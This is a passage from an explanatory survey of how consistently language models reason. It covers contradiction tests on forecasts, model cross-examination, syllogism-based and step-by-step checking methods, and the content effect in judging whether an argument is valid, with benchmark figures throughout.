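GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 broke the rules much more often when they made forecasts. On 175 questions paired with their opposites, GPT-4's two probabilities added up to less than 80 per cent or more than 120 per cent in 10.9 per cent of cases, compared with 52.6 per cent for GPT-3.5-turbo. GPT-4's advantage was much smaller on Bayes' rule, which requires P(A given B) × P(B) to equal P(B given A) × P(A). It failed 59 per cent of these tests and GPT-3.5-turbo failed 69 per cent, though a gap of just four percentage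 points between the two products counted as a failure here. Random variation explained only a small part of the incoherence. When Fluri and colleagues asked the same question four times in identical words, they found less than a fifth as many large discrepancies as when they paraphrased it.

For the legal task, researchers asked GPT-3.5-turbo whether to grant bail to 1,560 suspects, then changed the criminal records and asked again. In 78 cases (5 per cent), the model refused bail on the original record but granted it on a worse one. This low rate doesn't show that the decisions were good, because a model that refused bail to everyone would never contradict itself on this test.

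### Do coherent forecasters make better forecasts?

Paleka and colleagues checked whether coherence predicts accuracy, using questions whose outcomes were already known. They measured accuracy by the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster that always gives 50 per cent scores 0.25.

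How well contradictions predicted a forecaster's accuracy depended on which rule was broken. On 242 questions from forecasting sites, violations of the conditional probability rule had a correlation of 0.92 with the Brier score, a measure of forecasting error, so forecasters that broke this rule less were usually more accurate. On 1,000 questions that a model wrote from news articles, the correlation was 0.71. For the negation rule, the correlation was 0.60 on the first set and −0.36 on the second, where forecasters that broke the rule less tended to be less accurate. For all ten rules combined, the correlations were 0.62 and 0.49.

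Some of this link exists because better models are both more coherent and more accurate at forecasting. Even the models' error rates on MMLU, a general knowledge test, had correlations of 0.55 and 0.38 with their Brier scores, not far below the combined coherence figures. The comparison covers only a small group of forecasters. It suggests that coherence can help users choose among forecasters before anyone knows the outcomes, but users can't judge from it how far to trust one coherent forecast.

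### Cross-examination

With fixed rules, the tester has to decide in advance which questions to ask. In *LM vs LM*, Cohen, Hamri and colleagues (2023) left that choice to a language model. This model, the examiner, writes questions about a claim for the model that made it, the examinee. The examiner asks follow-up questions for up to five rounds, then labels the claim correct or incorrect. The same model can serve as both examiner and examinee, with different instructions for each role.

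In one example, the examinee had claimed that the Greek god of marriage is Hera. When the examiner asked who the god of marriage is, the examinee named Hymenaeus, and it described Hera as the wife of Zeus and the goddess of marriage. The examiner asked more about Hymenaeus and then rejected the original claim.

Cohen and colleagues tried this on four sets of factual questions, running three examinations per claim and taking the majority verdict. When ChatGPT (GPT-3.5-turbo) examined its own claims, it caught between 76 and 84 per cent of the false ones, and between 82 and 87 per cent of the claims it rejected were false. GPT-3 did slightly worse. Asking ChatGPT whether it was sure caught only 18 to 36 per cent of the false claims. The examinations required many extra questions, at six or seven each, and also led the models to reject some true claims. On PopQA, where ChatGPT made the most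 errors, the figures imply that it rejected about 15 per cent of its true claims.

Cohen and colleagues also read 96 of the examinations. In about 80 per cent of the cases where the examiner had accepted a false claim, the examinee had answered at least one of the examiner's questions wrongly. For example, a model claimed that an octahedron has eight vertices. Under questioning, it repeated the number and added that three edges meet at each vertex. An octahedron has six vertices, with four edges meeting at each. The model's answers describe a cube and are consistent with each other, so more questions about vertices and edges might not have revealed a contradiction.

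### Contradictions among several statements

Comparing answers two at a time can miss a contradiction. *Introducing Verification Task of Set Consistency with Set-Consistency Energy Networks* (Song, Son and Lee, 2025) gives an example with three statements: a train arrives at either 8 or 9 a.m., it doesn't arrive at 8, and it doesn't arrive at 9. Any two of these can be true together, but not all three. Pairwise checks also raise more false alarms as the set grows. Ten statements make 45 pairs, so a checker that wrongly flags 2 per cent of consistent pairs has about a 60 per cent chance of rejecting a consistent set, if its mistakes are independent.

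When Song and colleagues gave OpenAI's o3-mini whole sets of everyday sentences instead of pairs, its score rose from 0.66 to 0.92, where 1 is perfect. But when GPT-4o separately answered related questions about causes and effects, only 51 per cent of the resulting sets of answers were coherent. When Song and colleagues showed it the sets, it recognised just 39 per cent of the incoherent ones.

Chen et al. (2026), in *LogiConBench*, tested 14 models on program-generated sets of two to five statements. When told which statements to treat as true and which as false, the best models judged whether that combination was contradictory with 85 to 95 per cent accuracy. They did far worse when they had to find every consistent combination themselves. GPT-5, the best model on this task, found exactly the right combinations for 34 per cent of the sets on average, and for 41 per cent of the sets with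 two statements, which allow only four possible combinations. A user checking a model's existing answers for contradictions needs only the first skill, but a model needs the second to work out which of its answers could be true together.

More recent models still contradict themselves on simple logic. Gu and Chen (2026) wrote 350 questions and four variants of each for *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models*. Most variants had the same answer as the original. With reasoning off, GPT-5.4-mini answered 98.9 per cent of the original questions correctly but got all five versions right for only 60.3 per cent. So for at least 38.6 per cent of the questions, it got the original right and contradicted itself on a variant. It had the most trouble with contrapositives, such as replacing "if it is raining, the ground is wet" with "if the ground is not wet,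 it is not raining". With reasoning on, it got all five versions right for 85.4 per cent of the questions, and o4-mini, a reasoning model, did so for 96.9 per cent.

Reasoning didn't help the larger GPT-5.4 overall. With reasoning, it made fewer mistakes with negation, but on 250 questions about "all" and "some" it wrongly answered "cannot be determined" 119 times. Gu and Chen count a set of answers as consistent only if every answer is right, so these errors count against the model. If it had given that answer to every version of a question, it would have passed a test for contradictions alone.

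### Removing contradictions without removing errors

If a model accepts both a claim and its opposite, one of the two answers is wrong. Changing either answer removes the contradiction, but changing the correct one leaves both wrong. Suppose a method repairs 100 such pairs and changes the incorrect answer half the time. It removes every contradiction but produces 50 pairs with no errors and 50 with two, so the total number of errors stays at 100. Training that rewards only coherence could have the same result, because it scores a pair with two errors as highly as a pair with none.

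Paleka and colleagues tried a repair of this kind on forecasts by GPT-4o mini. Their program sent the model related questions, adjusted the probabilities until they satisfied a rule and returned the adjusted forecast. The forecasts became more consistent with the rules the program enforced, but they didn't reliably become more consistent with other rules or more accurate. Enforcing a rule can make a good forecast worse. In the election example, the program would change both forecasts from 60 per cent to 50, even if 60 per cent was a good estimate for one of the parties. A forecaster that answers 50 per cent to every question also passes the negation and paraphrase tests, although its forecasts don't distinguish likely events from unlikely ones.

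Other repairs did raise accuracy. In *Maieutic Prompting*, Jung, Welleck and colleagues (2022) had GPT-3 explain why a statement might be true and why it might be false, then do the same for those explanations. A program kept only the lines of explanation that ended in a statement GPT-3 judged consistently, calling it true and its negation false, or the reverse. A solver then labelled the statements true or false in the way that best fitted GPT-3's answers and the links between the statements. On three sets of questions about common sense and facts, this method scored 72.5, 69.5 and 85.2 per cent, against 61.4, 60.8 and 70.5 for voting. It also used a small, separately trained model to judge which explanations supported or contradicted each other.

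The program's filter lets reversed pairs through, so the gain suggests that GPT-3's coherent answers to these questions were more often true than false. *Logical Consistency Under Pressure* reports a smaller gain with newer models. Its method of finding and repairing contradictions between a model's answers was tested on 17 models. On average, it raised the share of coherent question sets by 6.6 percentage points and accuracy on single questions by 2.8 points.

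## How is a conclusion rewritten as a syllogism and checked step by step?

Rewriting a conclusion as a syllogism can expose a false premise that all of a model's answers share.

### From a conclusion to a list of premises

In the invented contract dispute, a checker, who can be a person or a fresh call to the model, would go through six steps:

1. State the conclusion: the notice of 28 March was in time.
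2. State the general premise: notice within 30 days of delivery is in time.
3. State the particular premise: this notice came 27 days after delivery.
4. Supply the unstated premises: the goods arrived on 1 March, and the contract sets no other condition, such as notice in writing.
5. Test whether the conclusion follows, taking every premise as true. It does.
6. Test each premise separately, ignoring the conclusion. The dates match the user's account and the count of 27 days is correct, but the contract gives the buyer 30 days from dispatch, so the general premise is false.

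The error shows up only at the sixth step, and only if the checker can compare the premise with the contract's wording. A model that judges the premise from memory may well accept it, because a notice period that starts on delivery is an ordinary term.

The fourth step matters most when an argument is short. If the model had written only "the notice came 27 days after delivery, so it was in time", the false premise would not have appeared. A checker who asks what else must be true for the conclusion to follow has to write that premise down. But a suitable extra premise can make any argument valid, so adding one doesn't support the conclusion, and the checker still has to test whether the premise is true.

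Stating assumptions doesn't reliably improve a model's answers either. In *Let's Argue Both Sides*, Eskandari Miandoab and Sarathy (2024) had models state what each possible answer would have to assume, then choose the answer with the most plausible assumptions. With GPT-4o mini, this method beat ordinary step-by-step reasoning on three of nine tasks and did worse on the other six. It scored higher at telling valid arguments from fallacies (71.2 against 63.2 per cent) but lower on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that require several facts (70.3 against 77.5 per cent).

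Models also seldom test premises unless the user tells them to. In *Don't Take the Premise for Granted*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) planted errors in 1,200 mathematics problems or in partial solutions supplied with them. One problem, for example, gave the share of German books in a library as both 10 and 20 per cent. The 15 models pointed out between 4.0 and 40.5 per cent of the errors without a hint, and between 53.5 and 77.9 per cent when the prompt told them to check the premises. OpenAI's o4-mini went from 4.0 to 74.2 per cent, so it could find most of the errors but almost never mentioned them unasked. These rates cover only flawed problems, so they don't show how often the same instruction makes a model object to a sound premise.

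### Answering in the form of a syllogism

In SR-FoT, a method by Wan and colleagues, a model builds a syllogism in five stages. Each stage is a separate call, with a prompt that omits some of the earlier text so that irrelevant material doesn't distract the model. "Context" in the table means any passage that comes with the question.

| Stage | What the model writes | What the prompt contains | What the prompt leaves out |
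|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | An explanation of the question | Question, context | Nothing |
| 2 | The general premise | Question, context, explanation | Nothing |
| 3 | A question that will lead to the particular premise | Question, context, general premise | Explanation |
| 4 | The particular premise | Context, stage 3 question | Original question, explanation, general premise |
| 5 | The answer | Original question, both premises | Context, explanation, stage 3 question |

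The method could easily repeat the mistake about the contract. Suppose the model misreads the clause at stage 2 and writes "delivery". The question at stage 3 is then how many days after delivery the notice came, and the model correctly answers 27 at stage 4. By stage 5, the prompt no longer contains the contract, so nothing in it would reveal the misreading.

Wan and colleagues tested SR-FoT with GPT-3.5-turbo, DeepSeek-V2 and Qwen1.5-32B on StrategyQA, ScienceQA (multiple-choice science questions) and BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage). The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over the three models.

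| Method | Calls per question | ScienceQA | StrategyQA | BoolQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 1 | 87.5 | 91.4 | 82.8 |
| SR-FoT | 5 | 89.3 | 92.4 | 84.5 |
| Chain of thought with voting | 10 | 87.9 | 92.1 | 84.8 |
| SR-FoT with voting | 50 | 90.8 | 94.3 | 87.5 |

SR-FoT beat a single chain of thought in all nine combinations of model and dataset, by 1.5 percentage points on average. It beat a vote over ten chains of thought in five combinations, tied in one and lost in three, while using half as many calls. When SR-FoT also used voting, it beat the ten-chain vote in all nine combinations, by 2.6 points on average, but it needed five times as many calls. Wan and colleagues did not compare the two using the same number of calls. A vote over fifty chains of thought might not have matched SR-FoT with voting, since voting usually gains most from its first few samples.

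The evidence for hiding text from the model is weak. When the stage 4 prompt included the original question, DeepSeek-V2's accuracy on StrategyQA fell from 93.2 to 92.7 per cent, a difference of about 11 questions out of 2,290. Leaving out stage 3, so that the model wrote the particular premise directly, lowered accuracy more, from 91.8 to 89.4 per cent on ScienceQA.

SR-FoT also improved the reasoning somewhat. Wan and colleagues read 150 of GPT-3.5-turbo's answers by each method and counted those in which every step was correct and followed from the last. SR-FoT produced 135 and chain of thought 122. They also examined 150 wrong SR-FoT answers and traced the error to the general premise in 38 cases, the stage 3 question in 23, the particular premise in 48 and the final inference in 41. A perfect test of whether the conclusion follows from the premises would therefore have caught only about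 a quarter of these errors.

SR-FoT always produces a new answer rather than evaluating an earlier one. Someone who already has a conclusion can run SR-FoT and see whether the answers match, but this only compares two samples. Finding where an existing argument goes wrong requires a method that checks the argument's own steps.

### Auditing the steps

*Deductive Verification of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Ling, Fang and colleagues, 2023) introduces a format for this called Natural Program. The model first lists and numbers the statements in the question. It then numbers each step of its reasoning and cites the earlier statements that the step uses, citing as few as possible.

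The model judges whether each step is correct in a separate call that includes only that step and the statements it cites. The program runs this check three times per step and takes the majority verdict. It accepts a chain only if every step passes. In the full method, the model writes ten chains for each question, and the program takes a vote among the accepted ones. If it accepts none, it can return "unknown". With five steps per chain, this takes 150 checking calls in addition to the ten that write the chains.

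In one problem, March had 0.81 inches of rain and April had 0.35 inches less. ChatGPT subtracted correctly and got 0.46, but cited only the statement about the difference. The check rejected this step because deriving April's rainfall also requires the March figure.

Ling and colleagues tested how well the check detected errors on six datasets, each with 50 sound and 50 flawed chains. When ChatGPT judged a whole chain in one call, it accepted 97 per cent of the sound chains but caught 7 per cent of the flawed ones, for an overall accuracy of 52 per cent. With Natural Program, it accepted 85 per cent of the sound chains and caught 54 per cent of the flawed ones, and overall accuracy rose to 69 per cent. Much of the improvement came from the short lists of premises. When the prompt for each step contained all the earlier statements, accuracy was 57 per cent.

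The check caught 84 per cent of flawed chains on school arithmetic from GSM8K. It caught only 6 per cent on a task that requires joining the last letters of several words, perhaps because each step in that task depends on all the steps before it.

Better detection did not make the final answers more accurate. Writing in the Natural Program format often helped a little, but filtering out the rejected chains then lowered accuracy slightly, for example from 92.98 to 92.60 per cent on the last-letter task. Ling and colleagues attribute much of this to chains like the one about rainfall, which reach the right answer through flawed reasoning. Such chains add correct answers to an ordinary vote, but the filter removes them. A user who needs a defensible argument may accept that loss, but the extra calls don't help someone who only needs the answer.

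The check also missed misreadings. In one problem, Melanie has 10 quarters and 17 pennies and receives more pennies from her parents. ChatGPT took "pennies" to mean an amount of money, converted the quarters into 250 pennies and added them. The check did not catch this, although the numbered statements described the coins correctly. In the contract case, if the model copied the clause word for word into the first statement, a checker could notice that counting from 1 March doesn't fit "dispatch". If the model paraphrased the clause as "delivery", the checker would see only the paraphrase and couldn't find the error. Copying premises word for word takes little effort and gives the checker a chance to find such errors.

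Most arguments aren't written in the Natural Program format. *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs* (Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues, 2025) adapted the idea to ordinary finished chains of thought. A model first works out which earlier statements each step needs, then judges the step using only those. *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) uses GPT-5 for the same kind of premise search. The search can include an extra premise with little harm, but a sound step can look unsupported if a premise it needs is missing. GPT-4o found about 94 per cent of the necessary premises in solutions to GSM8K problems.

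Mukherjee and colleagues also distinguish steps that are themselves wrong from accumulation errors, which follow correctly from an earlier mistake. In the contract case, "28 March is within the period" would be an accumulation error, because it follows correctly from the wrong starting day. A program finds these errors by following the links between premises and marking every step that depends on a wrong one.

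On GSM8K solutions with wrong final answers, this helped Llama 3.1 70B identify 75 per cent of the steps that were themselves wrong, compared with 61 per cent when the prompt contained the full solution so far. It also identified 58 per cent of accumulation errors, compared with 12 per cent, but recognised fewer of the correct steps, 89 per cent instead of 97. The reference labels came from another model, o1-preview, and when people checked a sample of 71, they disagreed with five of its error labels.

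*Probabilistic Soundness Guarantees in LLM Reasoning Chains* (You, Xue and colleagues, 2025) introduces ARES, a method that sometimes leaves out doubtful steps. It goes through the argument many times. At each step, a model estimates the probability that the step follows from the statements kept so far, and the program keeps the step with that probability. A step's score is its average probability over all the passes, so a conclusion that depends on a doubtful step gets a low score.

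On long artificial chains, ARES detected errors far better than earlier methods. On PRMBench, a benchmark of more natural solutions, it did no better than asking GPT-4o mini to judge all the steps together. It also requires many passes. For ten steps, the formula of You and colleagues requires about 300 passes to bring every score within 0.1 of its true average with 95 per cent confidence, which means up to 3,000 judgements. This guarantee covers only the sampling error, so more passes don't help if the model that judges the steps is wrong. ARES also assumes that the starting premises are true, so it would not catch the misread contract clause.

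### Why long arguments are hard to pass

Natural Program rejects a chain if a single step fails, which becomes a severe rule as chains grow. Suppose a checker passes each sound step with probability 0.95, independently of the others. A sound argument of ten steps then passes with probability

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60,

so the checker rejects four out of ten such arguments. With twenty steps, it rejects 64 per cent. To pass 95 per cent of sound ten-step arguments, it would have to pass about 99.5 per cent of sound steps.

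The same multiplication applies to the model that writes the argument. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) gives the probability that all *n* steps are correct as (1 − *ε*)ⁿ, if each step goes wrong independently with probability *ε*. At an error rate of 5 per cent per step, a three-step argument has a 14 per cent chance of containing at least one error.

A sound argument with many steps is much more likely to be rejected than one with a single step, but passing the check is no stronger evidence that it is sound. Suppose the checker accepts a sound step 95% of the time and a flawed step half the time. A sound ten-step argument then passes with probability 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60, while one with a single flawed step passes with probability 0.5 × 0.95⁹, or about 0.32. The sound argument is 1.9 times as likely to pass, the same ratio as for a one-step argument (0.95 against 0.5).

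Taking the majority of three verdicts on each step would help a great deal if the verdicts were independent. A sound step would then pass 99.3 per cent of the time and a sound ten-step argument 93 per cent of the time. Ling and colleagues measured a smaller benefit on a set of simple arithmetic problems. The share of sound chains that passed rose from 86 per cent with one verdict per step to 90 with three and 92 with ten, while the share of flawed chains caught rose only from 38 to 40 per cent. The checker seems to make the same mistake about the same step each time, just as a model can give the same wrong answer on every sample.

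A more lenient rule averages the step scores. *General Purpose Verification for Chain of Thought Prompting* (2024) has a model score each step for relevance and for consistency with earlier steps, while a program checks the arithmetic in mathematics problems. The method takes the geometric mean of each kind of score, so ten steps at 0.95 give 0.95. It combines these means with the probability that the model assigned to the text and picks the highest-scoring of 40 chains. With the open model Falcon-40B, this scored 45.9 per cent on GSM8K, against 40.5 for picking the most probable chain. The method beat that simpler rule on six of nine datasets. However, averaging can hide a fatal mistake, because nine steps at 0.95 and one at 0.3 still have a mean of 0.85.

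### Critical questions

In many everyday arguments, the conclusion is reasonable unless something counts against it, but it isn't certain. The philosopher Stephen Toulmin proposed a scheme for such arguments in *The Uses of Argument*. *Critical-Questions-of-Thought* (Castagna, Sassoon and Parsons, 2024) explains the scheme with Toulmin's own example. Harry was born in Bermuda (the data), so Harry is presumably British (the claim, with "presumably" as its qualifier). The warrant linking the data to the claim is that people born in Bermuda are British, and its backing is the nationality law of the time. A rebuttal would be that Harry has since given up British nationality.

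A syllogism has no separate place for a warrant's backing. In the contract case, the warrant is that notice within 30 days of delivery is on time, and its backing should be a clause in the contract. A checker who has to quote that clause will see that it says "dispatch", not "delivery".

Argumentation theorists attach critical questions to common types of argument, and a conclusion stands only if the arguer can answer them. Castagna and colleagues wrote eight general questions based on Toulmin's scheme. These include whether evidence or accepted facts support the premises, whether the logical links are valid, and whether the conclusion is plausible. The model drafts a plan for solving the problem, without giving an answer, and then applies the questions to the plan. If at least seven of the eight answers are positive, it follows the plan to produce an answer. Otherwise it drafts a new plan.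 After five failed rounds the threshold drops to five positive answers, and after ten the model uses its latest plan even if it fails the check.

The contract argument could pass this test on the first attempt. Its premises are clear, its inference is valid and its conclusion is plausible. Even if the model correctly found that nothing in the contract supports the general premise, the argument would still have seven positive answers. Counting positive answers gives all eight questions equal weight, but a single false premise can make a conclusion wrong. The question about plausibility is also risky, since a model may approve a bad inference because the conclusion seems believable.

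Castagna and colleagues tested the method with five models on 40 reasoning and mathematics questions, and GPT-4o graded the answers from 1 to 10. On average, scores were about 5 per cent higher than with either plain answers or step-by-step reasoning. GPT-4o's own score on the reasoning questions rose from 8.3 to 8.45. In the two models tested this way, drafting a plan without applying the method's questions gave nearly half of the total gain, so the questions themselves added only a fraction of a point. The sample is small, and GPT-4o graded its own answers along with the others.

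Questions written for a particular argument could be more probing than a fixed list. For example, "From which event does the contract count the 30 days?" would directly expose the misreading. But Calvo Figueras and Agerri (2025), in *Benchmarking Critical Questions Generation*, collected about 5,000 questions with human annotations, tested 11 models and concluded that writing such questions remains difficult for models.

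### Taking the general premise from a statute

Syllogisms suit legal reasoning well because the general premise is usually already written down. In *Legal Syllogism Prompting*, Jiang and Yang (2023) used a short prompt that explains how law, facts and judgment form a syllogism and asks the model to reason in that form. They tested it with a version of GPT-3 on 800 Chinese criminal cases, 100 for each of eight charges, which they chose partly because the model already handled them fairly well. The model named the right charge in 68.5 per cent of cases, compared with 64.5 per cent when it answered directly and 58.75 per cent when it reasoned step by step. Each method used one model call per case.

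In one case, the defendant kicked the victim to the ground and took a phone by force. Reasoning step by step, the model treated the kick and the taking as separate acts and gave the charges as theft and assault. Using a syllogism, it started from the law on robbery, which covers both acts together, and gave the correct charge.

The model was still writing the law from memory and sometimes got it wrong. In one case, its general premise was that negligently causing serious injury constitutes intentional injury, which led to the wrong charge. In another, it cited Article 266 for robbery instead of Article 263 but still reached the right charge. A reader could quickly find both mistakes by checking the criminal code.

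A system can also look up the law. *An Explicit Syllogistic Legal Reasoning Framework for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes one called SyLeR. For each question, it retrieves the closest match among 54,114 Chinese statutes, along with three court decisions linked to that statute. A model then summarises these texts as the general premise, takes the particular premise from the user's question and draws a conclusion. Zhang and colleagues first trained the model on syllogisms that GPT-4o had written, then used reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good outputs.

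SyLeR's answers overlapped more with the reference answers than the other tested systems' answers did, and human raters gave them 4.65 out of 5 for correctness, compared with 4.41 for the best of three other training methods. But the training rewards a general premise for resembling the retrieved texts, not for being accurate. Replacing "dispatch" with "delivery" would probably reduce the reward very little, because it changes only one word in a long passage. Retrieval makes the correct wording available, but someone still has to compare the premise with it.

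The retrieved statute can also be the wrong one for the case. *Universal Legal Article Prediction* (2025) tests for this with a syllogism that has a candidate article as the general premise and the facts of the case as the particular one. If the facts don't meet the article's conditions, the article doesn't apply, even if the model quoted it accurately.

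## Does the model judge the logic or the plausibility?

A step check relies on a model to judge whether a conclusion follows from its premises, and the model can misjudge this because the conclusion sounds true. Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022), in *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks*, compare two arguments much like these:

- All students read. Some readers write essays. So some students write essays.
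- All students read. Some readers are professors. So some students are professors.

Both arguments have the same invalid form, because the readers in the second premise might all be people who aren't students. The flaw is obvious in the argument about professors but easy to miss in the one about essays, since we already believe that some students write essays. The content effect is the tendency to call an inference valid because its conclusion is believable, or to reject a valid one because its conclusion seems false.

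Psychologists found the effect in people decades before anyone could test language models for it. In a 1983 experiment that Lampinen and colleagues describe, participants accepted invalid syllogisms with believable conclusions about 90 per cent of the time.

### Measuring the effect

To separate logic from plausibility, researchers pair both valid and invalid arguments with believable and unbelievable conclusions. The two arguments about students cover the invalid cases. *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh, 2025) gives a valid argument with an unbelievable conclusion: all mammals walk, whales are mammals, so whales walk. The conclusion is false but follows from the premises.

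If *A* is a model's accuracy on each of the four combinations, then Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, define

content effect = ½ [(*A*(valid, believable) − *A*(valid, unbelievable)) + (*A*(invalid, unbelievable) − *A*(invalid, believable))].

A model that ignores plausibility scores 0, and one that judges by plausibility alone scores 1, or 100 percentage points. A model that calls every argument valid also scores 0, so a general tendency to give one answer doesn't count as a content effect.

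### What earlier models got wrong

Lampinen and colleagues gave syllogisms to people and to five models, including GPT-3.5 and versions of Google's PaLM 2. Both people and models were more accurate when the believability of the conclusion matched the validity of the argument. Their main error was to accept invalid arguments with believable conclusions. Larger models were generally more accurate, but believability didn't always affect them less, and adding a few solved examples to the prompt didn't remove the effect. The models also tended to be more confident when the conclusion was believable, so their confidence would be a poor guide to whether they had made this mistake.

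*A Systematic Analysis of Large Language Models as Soft Reasoners* (Bertolazzi, Gatt and Bernardi, 2024) asked models to choose a conclusion from nine options instead of judging a given one. Each question had two premises, and one option was "nothing follows", the right answer for 37 of the 64 possible patterns of premises. LLaMA-3 8B, reasoning step by step, chose "nothing follows" for only 0.8 per cent of the questions where it was right, compared with about 41 per cent for people in earlier studies. The model seemed to copy the quantifiers in the premises, such as "some" or "no", into its conclusion. A rule that did this predicted 83 per cent of the model's mistakes on these questions.

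When a conclusion did follow, LLaMA-3 8B found it 71 per cent of the time if it was believable and 53 per cent if it wasn't. Five solved examples of the same form narrowed this gap from 18 points to four, but the model still chose "nothing follows" for only 1.4 per cent of the questions where that was the correct answer. Fine-tuning (further training on a particular task) worked much better. After training on syllogisms made of invented words, the model got 97 per cent of the "nothing follows" questions right, along with 99 per cent of those with unbelievable conclusions. It may have learned patterns more than rules, though, since its accuracy on a separate test with invented words fell from 99 per cent with two premises to 85 per cent with four.

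### Reasoning before the verdict

Newer models do much better, especially if they reason before answering. The table gives accuracy in per cent from 2025 experiments in which Bertolazzi and colleagues asked models whether syllogisms about categories such as labradors, dogs and canines were valid.

| Argument | Qwen2.5-32B, direct answer | Qwen2.5-32B, reasoning first | Qwen3-14B, direct answer | Qwen3-14B, reasoning first |
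|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, believable | 100.0 | 98.7 | 97.3 | 95.3 |
| Valid, unbelievable | 60.9 | 93.1 | 60.9 | 92.5 |
| Invalid, believable | 67.5 | 86.6 | 90.8 | 99.1 |
| Invalid, unbelievable | 98.0 | 100.0 | 97.1 | 99.9 |

Reasoning cut the content effect from 35 points to under 10 for Qwen2.5-32B, and from 21 points to under 2 for Qwen3-14B.

The best of the 14 models that Poddar and colleagues tested showed almost no content effect. Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4.6 each judged at least 99 per cent of the syllogisms correctly, and their accuracy differed by less than two percentage points between arguments where belief and logic agreed and those where the two conflicted. For Llama 3.3 70B, the difference was 32 points.

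The large gaps for weaker models are less reliable. Poddar and colleagues included versions with invented words and counted their conclusions as unbelievable, so most arguments in the "agree" group are invalid and most in the "conflict" group are valid. Based on the number of syllogisms of each kind, a model that always answered "invalid" would score 78 per cent on the first group and 26 per cent on the second, and would appear to have a 52-point bias without considering plausibility at all. Llama 3.2 3B, which had the largest gap in the study (47 points), recognised only 16 per cent of the valid arguments. This problem doesn't affect the results for the strong models, which were nearly perfect on both groups.

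High scores on textbook syllogisms may not carry over to other material. *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* cites a 2025 study by Wysocka and colleagues in which models given no examples scored between 23 and 70 per cent on biomedical syllogisms. Specialist vocabulary and unfamiliar facts could both contribute to these scores, so the range alone doesn't measure a content effect.

Prior beliefs also affect how newer models revise a conclusion in light of new evidence. *DERELAB* (2026) tested this with rules that have exceptions and with properties that members of a category inherit. It found a significant bias towards prior beliefs in 17 of 19 combinations of model and type of reasoning. GPT-5.1's bias score was 0.94 on rules with exceptions and 0.25 on inherited properties. Extended reasoning suppressed the bias in Qwen3-32B, much as it did for syllogisms.

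### The SemEval competition

SemEval, a series of competitions in language processing, devoted one of its 2026 tasks to the content effect. In the simplest version, systems had to judge English syllogisms. Other versions added irrelevant premises, used up to 12 languages, or did both. The premises of one training example are that not all canines are fish and that no fish are mammals. Its conclusion, that every canine is a mammal, is true but doesn't follow from the premises.

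*YNJTC at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (Fu, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a hybrid system that achieved a perfect score on the English version of the task. A language model and a set of text patterns extract the syllogism's form, and a program looks it up in a table of the 24 classically valid forms. The verdict comes from the table, so plausibility can affect it only by causing an extraction error.

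Akinfaderin and Diallo (2026) combined five language-model classifiers with a solver. In *dutirshlee at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) instead fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model, with no solver, on syllogisms in which placeholders replaced the names of real things. The model reached 96.3 per cent accuracy.

The competition's ranking says less about the content effect than it seems to. Kartáč, Onderková and colleagues (2026), in *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, give the score for the English version as

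score = accuracy / (1 + ln(1 + content effect)),

with both quantities in percentage points. The organisers measured the content effect by averaging absolute differences in accuracy between the four combinations, so random errors almost always push it above zero. The English test had only 191 syllogisms. Kartáč and colleagues calculated that a model with 98 per cent accuracy and no bias would be expected to show a content effect of about 2.3 points, enough to reduce its score to less than half that of a perfect model. Only four English submissions had a content effect larger than chance would explain.

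The competition's measure also counts a preference for one answer as a content effect. A system that called everything invalid would have a content effect of 50 points by this measure but 0 by the 2025 formula of Bertolazzi and colleagues, so the figures from the two sources are not comparable.

### Validity and plausibility inside the model

A model's activations are the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. Bertolazzi and colleagues took a model's average activations on arguments it called valid and subtracted its average activations on arguments it called invalid. The difference is a direction that represents validity. They built a direction for plausibility the same way, from statements the model had called true or false.

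The validity and plausibility directions were similar, with a cosine similarity of roughly 0.5 to 0.6 in Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen3-14B (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated). Harmlessness, an unrelated concept, had little similarity to validity. Adding or subtracting the plausibility direction could also reverse a model's verdict on validity, so the similarity affects the model's answers. Bertolazzi and colleagues suggest that models confuse the two because most valid arguments in their training text also have true premises, but they didn't test this explanation.

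Researchers can reduce the effect by using such directions for activation steering. Bertolazzi and colleagues added the difference between the model's average activations when judging validity and when judging truth. In Qwen2.5-32B, this cut the content effect from 35 points to 7 without any reasoning, but accuracy rose only from 81.6 to 82.2 per cent. The intervention mostly spread the errors more evenly over the four combinations, which helps the checker catch believable mistakes.

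In *Mitigating Content Effects on Reasoning in Language Models Through Fine-Grained Activation Steering*, Valentino, Kim and colleagues (2025) steered models towards activations that had accompanied correct verdicts. With the best setting, Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy rose from 78 to 85 per cent, and their measure of its content effect fell from 31 points to 14. Two of the eight models didn't improve when answering without examples. A more elaborate version uses the most similar training arguments to choose how to steer the model on each argument. It raised accuracy by up to 15 points on models that had not responded to the simpler version. Those training arguments are labelled valid or invalid, so some of this gain may come from the labels and not from removing bias.

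*Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a related approach, in which a small network maps the activations for a sentence such as "All flowers need water" onto those for "All X need Y". All these methods require access to the model's activations, which users of commercial services usually don't have.

### How much a "valid" verdict is worth

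Because of the content effect, a "valid" verdict is the weakest evidence of validity when the conclusion is believable, which is when a user most needs the check. In the table above, Qwen2.5-32B without reasoning accepted all the valid arguments with believable conclusions and 32.5 per cent of the invalid ones, so a valid argument was about three times as likely to pass as an invalid one. With unbelievable conclusions, it accepted 60.9 per cent of valid arguments and 2.0 per cent of invalid ones, so a valid argument was about 31 times as likely to pass. When the model reasoned before answering, the ratio for believable conclusions rose to about seven, and the model accepted no invalid arguments with unbelievable conclusions.

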